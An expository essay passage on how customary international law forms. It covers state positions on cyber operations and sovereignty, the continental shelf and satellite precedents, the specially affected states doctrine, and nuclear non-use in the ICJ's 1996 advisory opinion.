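The White House called the NotPetya attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences. A British minister said it showed "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Neither government identified a rule of international law that Russia had broken, so other states could tell only that the two governments were angry and thought Russia was responsible. In its 1915 notes to Germany about submarines, the United States had set out the rights of neutral ships, so other states could tell what rule it was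 defending.

### What eleven incidents showed

*A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examined eleven cyber incidents to see whether states behaved as if bound by the *Tallinn Manual*'s rules. The incidents included the hacking of Sony Pictures in 2014 and of the Democratic Party during the 2016 US election.

In another case, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which stopped customers from using them. The United States asked other governments for help, and in March 2016 it published criminal charges against seven Iranians who, it said, had worked for companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Prosecutors also accused one of them of getting into the control system of a dam in New York state. The attorney general spoke of sabotage and a prosecutor said these were "no ordinary crimes", but the charges concerned American law, so they are not evidence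 of what the United States thought Iran owed it under international law.

Efrony and Shany found that states treated international law as optional in disputes over cyber operations, invoking it only when that was useful. States also had both acknowledged and unacknowledged dealings with each other, with different expectations for each. Some reserved a legal response for the most serious incidents. Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, although a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make them more willing.

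A study of known incidents cannot include operations that nobody detected, and the United States, the victim in many of the eleven cases, has its own reasons to stay vague. Mačák, in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, points out that the states with the strongest cyber forces are also the most exposed to attack. A strict rule would protect their networks but also restrict their operations, so they hesitate to commit to one. Tsagourias (2019), in *The Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, is more hopeful. He thinks states already share principles and norms for cyberspace and could turn them into rules if they keep talking and their interests converge.

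### What states agreed at the United Nations

The UN talks on cyberspace go back to a Russian draft resolution of 1998, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). From 2004 the UN set up a series of small groups of experts from selected governments. In 2013 experts from fifteen states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace.

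In 2015, experts from twenty states went further and recommended eleven norms of responsible behaviour. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Under others, it should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents or knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

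The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, so even perfect compliance would not by itself create custom. In 2021, Britain argued that because states had called the norm on the use of a state's territory non-binding, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary duty. The International Court of Justice had already recognized a general duty in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, holding that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

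The next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017. One dispute was over whether to apply self-defence and the law of armed conflict to cyberspace, which Cuba argued would legitimise war there. A later group of experts from 25 states agreed on a report in 2021. The group confirmed the eleven norms and noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. The same year, a working group open to all UN members also adopted a report by consensus, which gave the earlier conclusions much broader support.

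A second open-ended working group finished in July 2025. Its final report added little new, according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026). Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes how delegates disagreed about references to the exclusively peaceful use of information technology. China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan wanted to keep these references strong. Others wanted to soften them and stress instead that any use, including in war, must comply with international law. The group did agree on a permanent UN mechanism to continue the talks, so states no longer have to negotiate a new group every few years.

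Intrusions continued while the diplomats talked. That summer Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked hackers and others had exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software. Wired-Gov's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* says the intrusions affected hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

### National and regional positions

The UN reports established that international law applies but left most questions about how it applies open. States have tried to answer some of them in position papers. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, October 2026) counted 37 states that had published one, about a fifth of the UN's members. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released positions before the working group's last session, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead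 of UN talks*.

The African Union adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace in early 2024, and the European Union followed that November. Together the two organisations include just over eighty UN members. The African document is especially important because most early papers came from Western governments. But a text agreed among 55 governments is weaker evidence than 55 separate statements, since some members may have accepted it without forming a firm view of their own.

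General support for international law can also hide disagreement about specific rules. According to EU Cyber Direct, China accepts in theory that the UN Charter's principles, including sovereign equality and the ban on force, apply in cyberspace. Japan wanted the 2021 working group to go further and explicitly affirm the right of self-defence, humanitarian law and the rules on state responsibility.

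States' position papers on cyber operations mostly describe what states in general may do, and rarely mention operations that the issuing state has carried out or suffered. The United States objected that the Red Cross study of customary law gave more weight to what states said than to what they did. That objection is stronger for cyber operations, because nobody outside a government can check whether its secret operations follow its position paper.

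### Is sovereignty a rule or only a principle?

States agree that sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, matters in cyberspace. They disagree about whether a remote cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. On one view, sovereignty is a rule, so breaching it is unlawful. On the other, it is a principle behind narrower rules, such as the bans on force and on intervention, and a state acts unlawfully only if it breaks one of those rules.

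In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Most hacking is not coercive, so the ban on intervention does not cover it. If sovereignty is only a principle rather than a binding rule, much hacking breaks no rule of international law.

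Britain took this view in a speech by its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, on 23 May 2018. He called sovereignty fundamental but was "not persuaded" that it produced a specific ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The government's position, he said, was that no such rule existed in current law. A British minister had accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty three months earlier, so such language may carry little legal weight. Britain has since repeated Wright's position.

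France took the opposite view in 2019. Its armed forces ministry said that another state may commit at least a breach of sovereignty if it penetrates French systems without authorisation or causes effects on French territory by digital means. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand also treat sovereignty as a rule, but some of them require a certain level of harm for a breach. The African Union expressly rejected any such minimum and said that any unauthorised intrusion by a state into computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful.

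The American position has shifted since 1999, when Pentagon lawyers thought other states might regard an electronic intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, or even as "equivalent to a physical trespass". Efrony and Shany note that a Pentagon memorandum of January 2017 departed from that approach. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, argued that there was too little state practice and opinio juris to support a general ban on intrusions short of force or intervention. The United States told the UN in 2021 that some operations below those thresholds could be unlawful, but that remote operations on another state's territory were not unlawful in themselves.

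Suppose military hackers from one state break into the network of an electricity company in another. They install a hidden program that would let them return, but they copy no files and don't interrupt the power supply. Engineers find the program eight months later and trace it to the foreign army.

Under the British position, the hackers have probably broken no rule of international law, because they have coerced nobody. The victim can still prosecute them under its own law or expel diplomats. Under the French position, the victim can treat the intrusion as a breach of sovereignty and demand that it stop. It can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force, to make the other state comply. The African Union would also find a breach. Germany and Canada would probably not, since they exclude operations with negligible effects. The *Tallinn Manual* experts adopted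 a rule against violating sovereignty but disagreed about whether merely installing malware breaks it.

If the hackers later use the program to cut off a city's power until the national government changes its foreign policy, most of the disagreement disappears. Britain would regard that as coercion, and so as unlawful intervention. The other states could also call it a breach of sovereignty. The dispute matters most for intrusions that cause little harm or have no coercive purpose, and these are by far the most common.

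The strongest legal support for France comes from older cases, including *Lotus*, with its exception for acts on another state's territory. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges found that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters, although the minesweeping did no damage. But the warships were physically in those waters, whereas a hacker can operate from another country. The two sides dispute whether sending commands to a foreign computer amounts to exercising power on foreign territory.

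The French view is hard to reconcile with spying. States have long spied on each other without treating it as a general breach of international law, and a ban on every intrusion would put most intelligence services in constant violation, including those of states that support the ban. Brazil is one of the few governments to have complained in legal-sounding terms. After learning of American surveillance in 2013, its president told the General Assembly that intercepting communications showed disrespect for national sovereignty. Germany called the spying "completely unacceptable", but Schmitt and Vihul point out that this could be only a political judgement.

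Ney also relied on other states' silence about many known intrusions. That silence is weak evidence that states have a right to intrude, but it does count against the claim that there is a ban, because anyone making that claim must show that states generally regard intrusions as illegal.

Most published positions support some rule of sovereignty, so the British view is in the minority, but they differ on what the rule prohibits. A prohibition on operations that cause serious physical damage or loss of function on foreign territory is much closer to custom than a prohibition on every intrusion. If either becomes custom, Britain has objected early and clearly enough to claim to be a persistent objector.

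### Can lawyers interpret an unwritten rule?

Wright's refusal to extrapolate from a general principle raises a wider problem, because states developed most customary rules before computer networks existed. The international lawyer Ori Pomson argues that nobody can extend these rules to cyber operations simply by interpreting them, since custom, unlike a treaty, has no text to interpret. Lawyers have to go back to the practice and opinio juris that created a rule and check whether they cover the new activity. If they do not, the rule does not apply, however sensible it would be to extend it.

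Pomson bases his test on how international courts have chosen precedents. The judges in the *Lotus* case looked for a close analogy and disregarded accidents that involved only one ship. In the North Sea case, the court disregarded boundaries between states that face each other across the water, because the states in the dispute lay side by side. Pomson concludes that an earlier practice is relevant only if it does not differ significantly from the cyber operation in question.

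Pomson applies this to blockade, the wartime practice of closing an enemy's coast or airspace to traffic. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought it reasonable to apply the law of blockade to operations that cut off communications in and out of enemy-held territory. He disagrees, because a navy can capture a ship that runs a blockade and claim it as a prize, but nobody can capture a packet of data that way. Neutral ships must also change course to avoid a blockade, whereas networks reroute data without the sender noticing. He accepts that a navy could announce an ordinary blockade by email, because states have always given notice by whatever means were available.

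To determine opinio juris, Pomson asks what a state meant to accept. Old statements can cover new technology if the state worded them broadly enough. In 1964, for example, Czechoslovakia condemned "any external pressure" on a state's freedom to choose its political system. Pomson thinks this wording could cover a foreign disinformation campaign on social media.

The *Tallinn Manual*, by contrast, assumes that existing law applies to cyber operations. Its authors agreed on this unanimously and saw their task as working out how the law applies. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia convened them after a wave of attacks on the country in 2007 (Jensen, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, 2018). The first edition, of 2013, dealt mainly with war, and the second, in 2017, added peacetime operations. Schmitt and Vihul defend applying existing law on practical grounds. They thought new custom would form too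 slowly, so customary law would affect cyber conflict mostly through new interpretations of existing rules.

Pomson replies that states can write a treaty if custom does not meet their needs. He also rejects the complaint that searching old practice takes too much work, since governments already do it in litigation, as in the case over the Chagos Archipelago. His method usefully prevents experts from presenting a preferred policy as existing law. But its results depend heavily on the choice of comparison, as he partly concedes. A lawyer can compare the hidden program in the electricity network to trespass or to espionage, and each comparison leads to different precedents.

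In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice applied old principles to a new kind of weapon. This is consistent with Pomson's method because Russia, Britain and the United States had themselves accepted that the law of armed conflict applied to it. The opinion also suggests that states can extend a broad principle to a new technology fairly easily by saying that it applies, but that detailed rules, such as those on blockade, need more evidence.

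### Who writes the law when states stay quiet

In *The Decline of International Humanitarian Law Opinio Juris and the Law of Cyber Warfare* (2014), Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts argued that states had largely stopped explaining their legal views on how war is fought. Others, including the Red Cross, advocacy groups, international courts and academics, had offered their views instead. Schmitt and Watts worried that these bodies, which do not have to fight wars, might strike a different balance between military needs and humanitarian protection than states would. They urged governments to state their own legal views.

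Schmitt directed the *Tallinn Manual*, so he belongs to the groups he was describing. *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* is intended mainly for the legal advisers who tell governments what the law permits. The experts who wrote it did so in a private capacity, but the manual can still shape custom indirectly. When the Netherlands adopted much of their thinking on sovereignty in 2019, those views became the position of a state.

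The decline has partly reversed since 2014, when Schmitt and Vihul could cite little more than a few American and Dutch statements. The change is clearest in peacetime law, but states have said less about some parts of the law of war, such as the duties of neutral countries whose networks carry an attack.

### Which cyber rules are custom

States have accepted that several older customary rules apply to cyber operations, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these rules than for others. No rule specific to cyber operations has yet become custom.

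The ban on the use of force applies to cyber operations, and an operation that kills people or destroys property on a large scale can violate it as a bombing would. States have not agreed on whether purely economic damage could ever be serious enough to violate it. The ban on coercive intervention is also customary law. Britain and France accept that cyber operations can breach it, but governments differ over how much pressure counts as coercion. The ordinary rules of state responsibility apply too, so a state is responsible for what the hackers in its own armed forces do.

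Custom also forbids cyber attacks on civilians during an armed conflict, but governments disagree about what counts as an "attack". Some include only operations that cause injury or physical damage. Others also include operations that stop a system from working, and a few would include deleting data. Pomson finds that older practice covered only physical harm. On that reading, the prohibition would cover an operation that made a civilian computer overheat and catch fire, but not one that erased all its software.

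The evidence is too weak to show that two further proposals are customary law. Estonia argued in 2019 that states could take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally, but France rejected the idea the same year, and Pomson finds too little practice to support it. The *Tallinn Manual* also includes a duty for states to take all feasible steps to stop seriously harmful cyber operations launched from their territory. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether such a customary duty yet exists for cyberspace.

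## Leading states and fast-forming custom: satellites and the seabed

States have discussed cyber operations at the United Nations since 1998 without producing a customary rule specific to such operations. Offshore drilling and satellites led to new general rules much faster. In both cases, one or two leading states acted openly, and the rest copied them or did not object. Lawyers cite the two cases to show that custom can form quickly, and sometimes to argue that the practice of powerful states counts more than that of other states.

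### The seabed claim of 1945

Before 1945 a coastal state controlled a narrow belt of sea, often three miles wide, and the high seas beyond were open to everyone. The continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to a continent, often extends much further out. By the end of the Second World War, American companies wanted to drill for oil there.

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the natural resources of the continental shelf off the American coast belonged to the United States. On the same day, *Executive Order 9633* (1945) placed those resources under the control of the secretary of the interior. The waters above the shelf remained high seas, so foreign ships could sail there as before.

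Truman gave reasons that any coastal state could use. He described jurisdiction by "the contiguous nation" as "reasonable and just" because drilling depended on cooperation and protection from the shore, and because the shelf was an extension of the land. He added that oil deposits often continued from the land out under the sea, and that a coastal state had to watch what happened off its shores for its own protection.

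The claim was public from the start, and a New Zealand newspaper reported it within days under the headline *Oil Under Sea* (Papers Past). ABILA (1950), the American Branch of the International Law Association, listed the claims that followed, by Mexico in October 1945, Argentina in 1946, and Chile and Peru in 1947. It also listed an Argentine decree from January 1944, before Truman's proclamation, and Britain and Venezuela had divided the seabed between Venezuela and Trinidad by treaty in 1942. But it was Truman's proclamation that other states took up. According to Scharf (2014), in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law*, nobody protested against it, and half the world's coastal states had made similar claims within five years.

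For some years nobody could mine the shelf beyond the territorial sea, according to an American legal restatement quoted in Heller (2018), *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*. A government with no drilling rigs could therefore copy Truman's claim by decree, as easily as the United States had made it.

States did object when a claim went further. Chile and Peru claimed sovereignty over the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, and the United States protested in 1948. This makes the silence about the seabed better evidence of acceptance, because governments were paying attention and protested claims they disliked.

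By 1950 some commentators were calling the new doctrine virtually instant custom. Lord Asquith, arbitrating a dispute over an oil concession in Abu Dhabi, found in 1951 that it was not yet an established rule. The International Court of Justice settled the matter in its 1969 North Sea judgment, accepting a coastal state's basic right to its shelf as custom, but not the equidistance method for drawing boundaries. The right therefore took between five and twenty-four years to form, depending on which of these views one accepts.

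### Satellites overhead

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It circled the Earth about every 96 minutes and passed over many countries that the Soviet Union had not asked for permission. An aircraft would have needed permission, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The convention does not define the upper limit of that airspace.

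No government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory, and this silence meets the International Law Commission's conditions for acquiescence much better than the silence about drone strikes does. Both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites for an international year of scientific research, and radio amateurs around the world could pick up Sputnik's signal. A government that believed its airspace reached into orbit knew what was happening and had a clear reason to object.

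The United States had its own reason to stay silent, because it was planning satellites to photograph Soviet territory. Days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally helped establish freedom of passage in space. The Soviet Union objected to spying from orbit once American satellites began taking pictures in 1960, and in 1962 it asked the UN to ban it. It dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had spy satellites too.

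According to Koroma (2011), the two superpowers first discussed whether they could regulate space by analogy with air law. Their main concerns were the legal status of space and its possible military uses. The discussion soon moved to the United Nations, where the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1721 in December 1961. The resolution commended to states the principles that international law applies in outer space and that all states may freely explore and use space but may not appropriate it.

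In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a fuller declaration, resolution 1962. It repeated that states are free to explore and use space, and added that they are responsible for their national space activities, including those of private companies. The United States told the Assembly that it thought the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then made the main principles binding on its parties and added commitments such as a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

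Scharf notes that when the Assembly adopted the 1963 declaration, the practice behind it amounted to a few dozen flights by two states and the lack of protest from the countries below. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia and Indonesia, challenged part of the rule of free passage by claiming the stretches of orbit above them where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Other governments rejected the claim. The rule was already law by then, so the equatorial countries had objected too late to be exempt from it.

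States settled the rule of free passage for satellites without agreeing where space begins. They still have not agreed, although many people use a height of 100 kilometres. Nobody doubts, however, that a satellite in orbit is in space. A customary rule can thus be firm in clear cases while its boundary remains undefined.

### Can a unanimous vote make law by itself?

The space resolutions prompted the best-known argument for "instant" custom. In a 1965 article, the international lawyer Bin Cheng argued that custom has only one essential element, opinio juris, which is states' acceptance of a rule as law. In his view, practice matters as evidence of that acceptance. If states can show it in another way, such as a unanimous vote for a clearly worded resolution, a rule can form at once, without years of practice.

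Cheng thought that a General Assembly resolution could only provide evidence that states had already accepted a rule. He concluded that the space resolutions themselves did not bind UN members.

The International Law Commission rejects instant custom because practice takes at least some time to emerge. Scharf collects further objections to making law by resolution. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations, and in 1945 the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected a Philippine proposal to let it enact international law. Resolutions often blur what the law is with what their supporters want it to be. Governments may vote for a text to improve their image or as a compromise, as the United States did in 1962 with a resolution on compensation for seized property. Stephen Schwebel, a judge of the International Court of Justice, called this kind of agreement "fake consensus".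 Counting one vote as both practice and legal conviction overstates support for a rule, and a rule that rests only on votes may not survive once states have to act on it.

Lawyers still disagree about the legal effect of the space declarations (Lee and Freeland, 2003, *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*), but the rule of free passage in orbit does not depend on resolving that disagreement. Satellites had been crossing borders for four years before the first resolution, so the rule already had practice behind it, and the votes were evidence that states accepted that practice as lawful.

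### Does great change speed custom up?

Michael Scharf, an American law professor, argues that custom can form faster and with less state practice than usual during a period of fundamental change. He calls such a period a "Grotian moment", a term the scholar Richard Falk coined after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. Scharf's theory is more moderate than instant custom because it still requires some practice.

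Scharf examines six cases and thinks custom formed rapidly in four: the Nuremberg principles on war crimes, the continental shelf, outer space, and the extension of war crimes law to civil wars in the 1990s. It stalled in the other two. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to protect Kosovo Albanians, but the main governments involved then described the operation as exceptional instead of claiming a general right to intervene. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many states accepted American self-defence against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Scharf thinks fears of abuse and two judgments of the International Court of Justice then slowed any wider change in the law.

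Scharf observes that the states that acted first described their innovations as consistent with existing law, rather than as new. This made the innovations easier for other governments to accept. Truman's reasons for claiming the continental shelf fit this pattern.

It is less clear that upheaval itself speeds up the law. Ibrahim Gassama, whom Scharf quotes, warned that in times of turmoil it is always easy "to spot a turning point that is not there". Parts of Scharf's account are also hard to reconcile. He says that all six cases began with a state acting against existing custom, but he agrees with the legal scholar David Bederman that custom forms fastest where there are no rules yet. The North Sea judgment, which Scharf cites in support, allows a rule to form quickly but does not require less practice when events move fast.

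Space has since become a test of the theory. Reusable rockets and constellations of thousands of satellites have changed what people do there, perhaps as much as the first launches did. Yet in *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) finds that treaty-making has stalled and that attempts to develop new custom have not produced a coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding. Technological change creates a demand for rules, but custom still depends on states agreeing on them. Scharf (2024) considers another possible case in *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?*

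### Do powerful states count for more?

The jurist Charles De Visscher compared custom to a path that people wear across a field. Some leave deeper footprints because they are heavier or because their interests take them that way more often. Lawyers agree that states with a particular interest in a rule matter more in identifying it, but they disagree about whether military strength gives a state such an interest.

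According to Sulaiman's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (2025), the International Court of Justice introduced the idea of specially affected states in its North Sea judgment, although none of the three governments in the case had argued for it. The judges said that practice must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". They did not explain how to identify these states or how many could block a rule. Under the interpretation in *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), a new rule requires these states' acceptance, but their acceptance alone is not enough.

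The United States has used the idea to claim extra weight for military powers. In 1995 it told the court that custom on nuclear weapons could not form if the states that possess them objected. The judges did not adopt this argument. *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2007), by the government's lawyers John Bellinger and William Haynes, criticised the Red Cross study of customary humanitarian law for giving states with little experience of war the same weight as those with a great deal. The Pentagon's law of war manual goes further and says that states with a "distinctive history of participation" must support a rule before it becomes custom. *The Great Powers and the Formation of International Law* (Heller, 2025) objects that, taken literally, this requirement rewards the most belligerent states with a veto.

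Experience arguably deserves some weight, because armed forces that fight often have had to work out what a rule requires in practice, and a rule that all of them reject is unlikely to restrain anyone. In *Beyond Headcounts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Stanislau Lashkevich proposes a compromise. He would give more weight to states that regularly operate in the area a rule covers and openly explain their legal views, but only when several of them agree, so that no single state has a veto. Using this approach, he finds that the ban on reprisals against civilians is still contested as custom, mainly because the United States and Britain have not accepted it as an absolute customary ban.

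Kevin Jon Heller answers the American argument by saying that the states a weapon is used against are specially affected too. He argues in his 2018 article that applying the doctrine consistently would give countries in the Global South considerable power over custom. Two judges took a similar view in the nuclear weapons case. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, wrote that the test was who would suffer the consequences of using the weapon, not who owned it. Since nuclear war could destroy every state, he considered all states equally affected. Even under the Pentagon manual, both occupying and occupied states may qualify as specially affected.

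Heller has the better reading of the North Sea judgment, because the court referred to states' interests, not to their activity or experience. A country whose towns come under missile attack has at least as direct an interest in the rules on missiles as the country that fires them. But under his reading the targets of a weapon cannot make law alone, because its users are specially affected too. If the two groups disagree, neither a permission nor a ban is likely to become custom.

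The seabed and satellite cases cannot settle this dispute, because hardly anyone opposed the leading states. They show that a state that moves first can choose the terms of a rule, which is different from showing that its practice counts for more. Weaker states can also move first. The 200-mile claims that Chile and Peru made in 1947 helped start the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The major maritime powers opposed it at first, but several later claimed zones themselves. By 1985 the International Court of Justice had accepted it as custom, although most entitled coastal states had not yet claimed a zone.

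### What the weapons cases lacked

Truman's claim and Sputnik's flight were public, did no direct harm to other states, and were useful to others. Truman did take something from foreign oil companies and landlocked states, but nobody was yet producing oil on the parts of the shelf he claimed, so no government lost an existing business. Any coastal state could make the same claim. Few countries could launch a satellite in 1957, but the others lost nothing by letting one pass overhead, and they later benefited from satellite weather forecasts and communications.

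Submarine warfare met only some of these conditions. Governments announced their war zones, and other navies copied the method. But torpedoes killed neutral sailors and passengers, whereas satellites did no harm to the countries they passed over, so neutral countries had nothing to gain from letting the practice continue.

City bombing was just as visible, and all the major air powers copied it, but few governments wanted to recognise a right to bomb cities that their enemies could also use against them. Coastal states had no such reason to hesitate over the continental shelf, because accepting a neighbour's right to its shelf strengthened their claim to their own.

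Drone strikes also began partly in secret, and they harm the country where the missile lands. Many governments can now buy armed drones, but few want their neighbours to have the right to strike abroad that the United States has claimed, as the exchange of strikes between Iran and Pakistan showed.

Most cyber intrusions do little visible damage, so in that respect they are more like a satellite passing overhead than a bombing raid. Many states can also carry them out, but they don't do so openly. The Soviet Union stopped asking for a ban on spy satellites once it was using them itself, and it and the United States each knew that the other's satellites were overhead. This suggests that openness could help states to agree. Governments also spy on each other through computer networks, but they have not openly accepted this conduct from one another.

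## Whether holding back can create a legal duty: nuclear weapons

Supporters of a customary ban on nuclear weapons rely on states' non-use of them, rather than on open acts like those that produced the rules on the seabed and on satellites. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although nine states now have them and several of those states have fought wars since. Deliberate restraint can count as state practice, but its legal effect depends on why states held back.

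### Four ways to hold back

Suppose that Norland, the invented state with the engine-stalling device, stops using it. Its generals may fear that the neighbours will retaliate in kind, in which case Norland is acting out of prudence and can start again when the danger passes. Or the government may announce that it has no plans to use the device and hopes that others will show similar restraint. This is a political pledge, so critics could embarrass Norland for dropping it, but Norland would not be breaking the law.

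If Norland's president publicly promises never to use the device again, and intends the promise to be binding, other states can demand that Norland keep it. But Norland has not accepted that the law already forbade the device. Its restraint helps build a customary ban only if it believes the law requires that restraint and holds back for that reason.

The judges in the *Lotus* case stated this condition in 1927. France had argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions on the high seas, and that this showed tacit consent to a rule leaving such cases to the ship's own country. The judges answered that even if this were true, it would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. There could be a custom only if the abstention was "based on their being conscious of having a duty to abstain". As evidence against such a duty, the judges noted that the French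 and German governments had apparently not protested when Italian and Belgian courts tried collision cases, though they probably would have if they had thought the trials illegal.

### Promises that bind one state

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but its officials kept talking about the tests in public. In June 1974 the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the French president told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out the embassy's qualification, he confirmed that he had.

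Australia's attorney general thought these assurances were legally worthless, and told the Senate in September that they gave Australia no protection against further tests. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed, holding that a state can bind itself by a public statement, spoken or written, if it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges read the French statements as a whole, gave most weight to the president's, and concluded that France had made a binding commitment to the whole world. They based the obligation on good faith, because other governments were entitled to rely on France's statements.

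The judges therefore did not need to decide whether atmospheric testing was illegal. France had always maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law, and the judges said this did not affect its promise to stop. But it does matter for custom, because a government that denies any existing duty to stop is not showing opinio juris when it stops.

The International Law Commission (2006) later drew up ten guiding principles on such declarations. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office, and other representatives may be able to do so within their fields. To be binding, a promise must be clear and specific, and lawyers should read it narrowly if its scope is in doubt. A state cannot withdraw a binding promise arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the promise's terms, how far others have relied on it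 and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

A unilateral declaration cannot impose duties on other states unless they clearly accept them. It can still start a custom if other states take it up, as the Commission says happened with Truman's claim to the continental shelf. A promise of restraint could start a custom in the same way, but other governments would have to treat the restraint as legally required, not just make similar promises.

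In April 1995 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of these weapons. All except China made an exception for an attack by such a state in alliance with a nuclear power. Some non-nuclear states doubted that these promises were binding, and the International Law Commission said in a footnote that the content of the statements supported their doubts. China has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, though it may still use them to retaliate.

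### The case for a customary ban

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request followed a campaign by groups of doctors, lawyers and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

Those who argue that customary law bans the use of nuclear weapons say that states have consistently refrained from using them since 1945, and have done so out of legal conviction. As evidence of that conviction, they cite a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that call the use of these weapons illegal. Some scholars add that nuclear weapons carry a stigma so strong that military calculation cannot explain why governments have held back. If all this is true, there is both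 a general practice and opinio juris, which together establish a customary ban.

Nobody disputed before the Court that states had refrained from using the weapons, but the states that defended nuclear weapons gave another reason for it. They said they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence against an attack that threatened their vital security interests, and that the occasion had fortunately never arisen. Deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear response, is also state practice. States that rely on it build the weapons, deploy them and plan to use them, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that every use is illegal.

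In paragraph 67 of its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to pronounce on the policy of deterrence. But it noted that states were "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years of non-use expressed a legal conviction, and said that it could not find one in these circumstances. This is essentially the *Lotus* test, and the argument that non-use shows a legal duty fails it for the same reason the French argument did, because states could have abstained either from a sense of duty or by choice each time.

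The General Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons did not establish a legal duty either. The first, resolution 1653 of 1961, declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. Supporters told the Court that such opposition did not matter, because the Assembly was only applying existing rules of war to nuclear weapons, and a vote against an existing rule does not abolish it. The judges accepted that a series of resolutions may show a legal conviction developing. But several of these had attracted many negative votes and abstentions, so the judges found that they fell short of establishing one.

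The judges also noted that in 1961 the Assembly had described the effects of nuclear weapons and then applied general rules to them. They reasoned that if a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could simply have cited it. This is a fair point about 1961, but it is weak evidence on whether a ban could have formed over the next 35 years. The divided votes and the policy of deterrence are stronger objections, because both continued throughout that period.

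Treaties also helped the supporters less than they had hoped. Under a protocol to the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, all five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union attached statements that kept some freedom to act, for example if a member joined a nuclear power in an attack. The treaty's members knew about these statements and had an obvious reason to reply, but none objected. Their silence is therefore much better evidence of acceptance than most governments' silence about drone strikes.

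In paragraph 73, the International Court of Justice referred to a "nascent opinio juris" against nuclear weapons, but found that states' continued strong adherence to deterrence made it hard for a customary rule specifically banning them to emerge.

### The casting vote and what it left open

The judges found no specific ban, then applied the general law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on the result, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. The majority held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to that law, but they could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State" was at stake.

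The journal comment *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* calls this narrow majority misleading. Three of the seven judges who voted against the finding, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, had also voted against the earlier finding that there was no comprehensive ban. They wanted a stronger prohibition. At least ten of the fourteen judges therefore thought that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in most circumstances.

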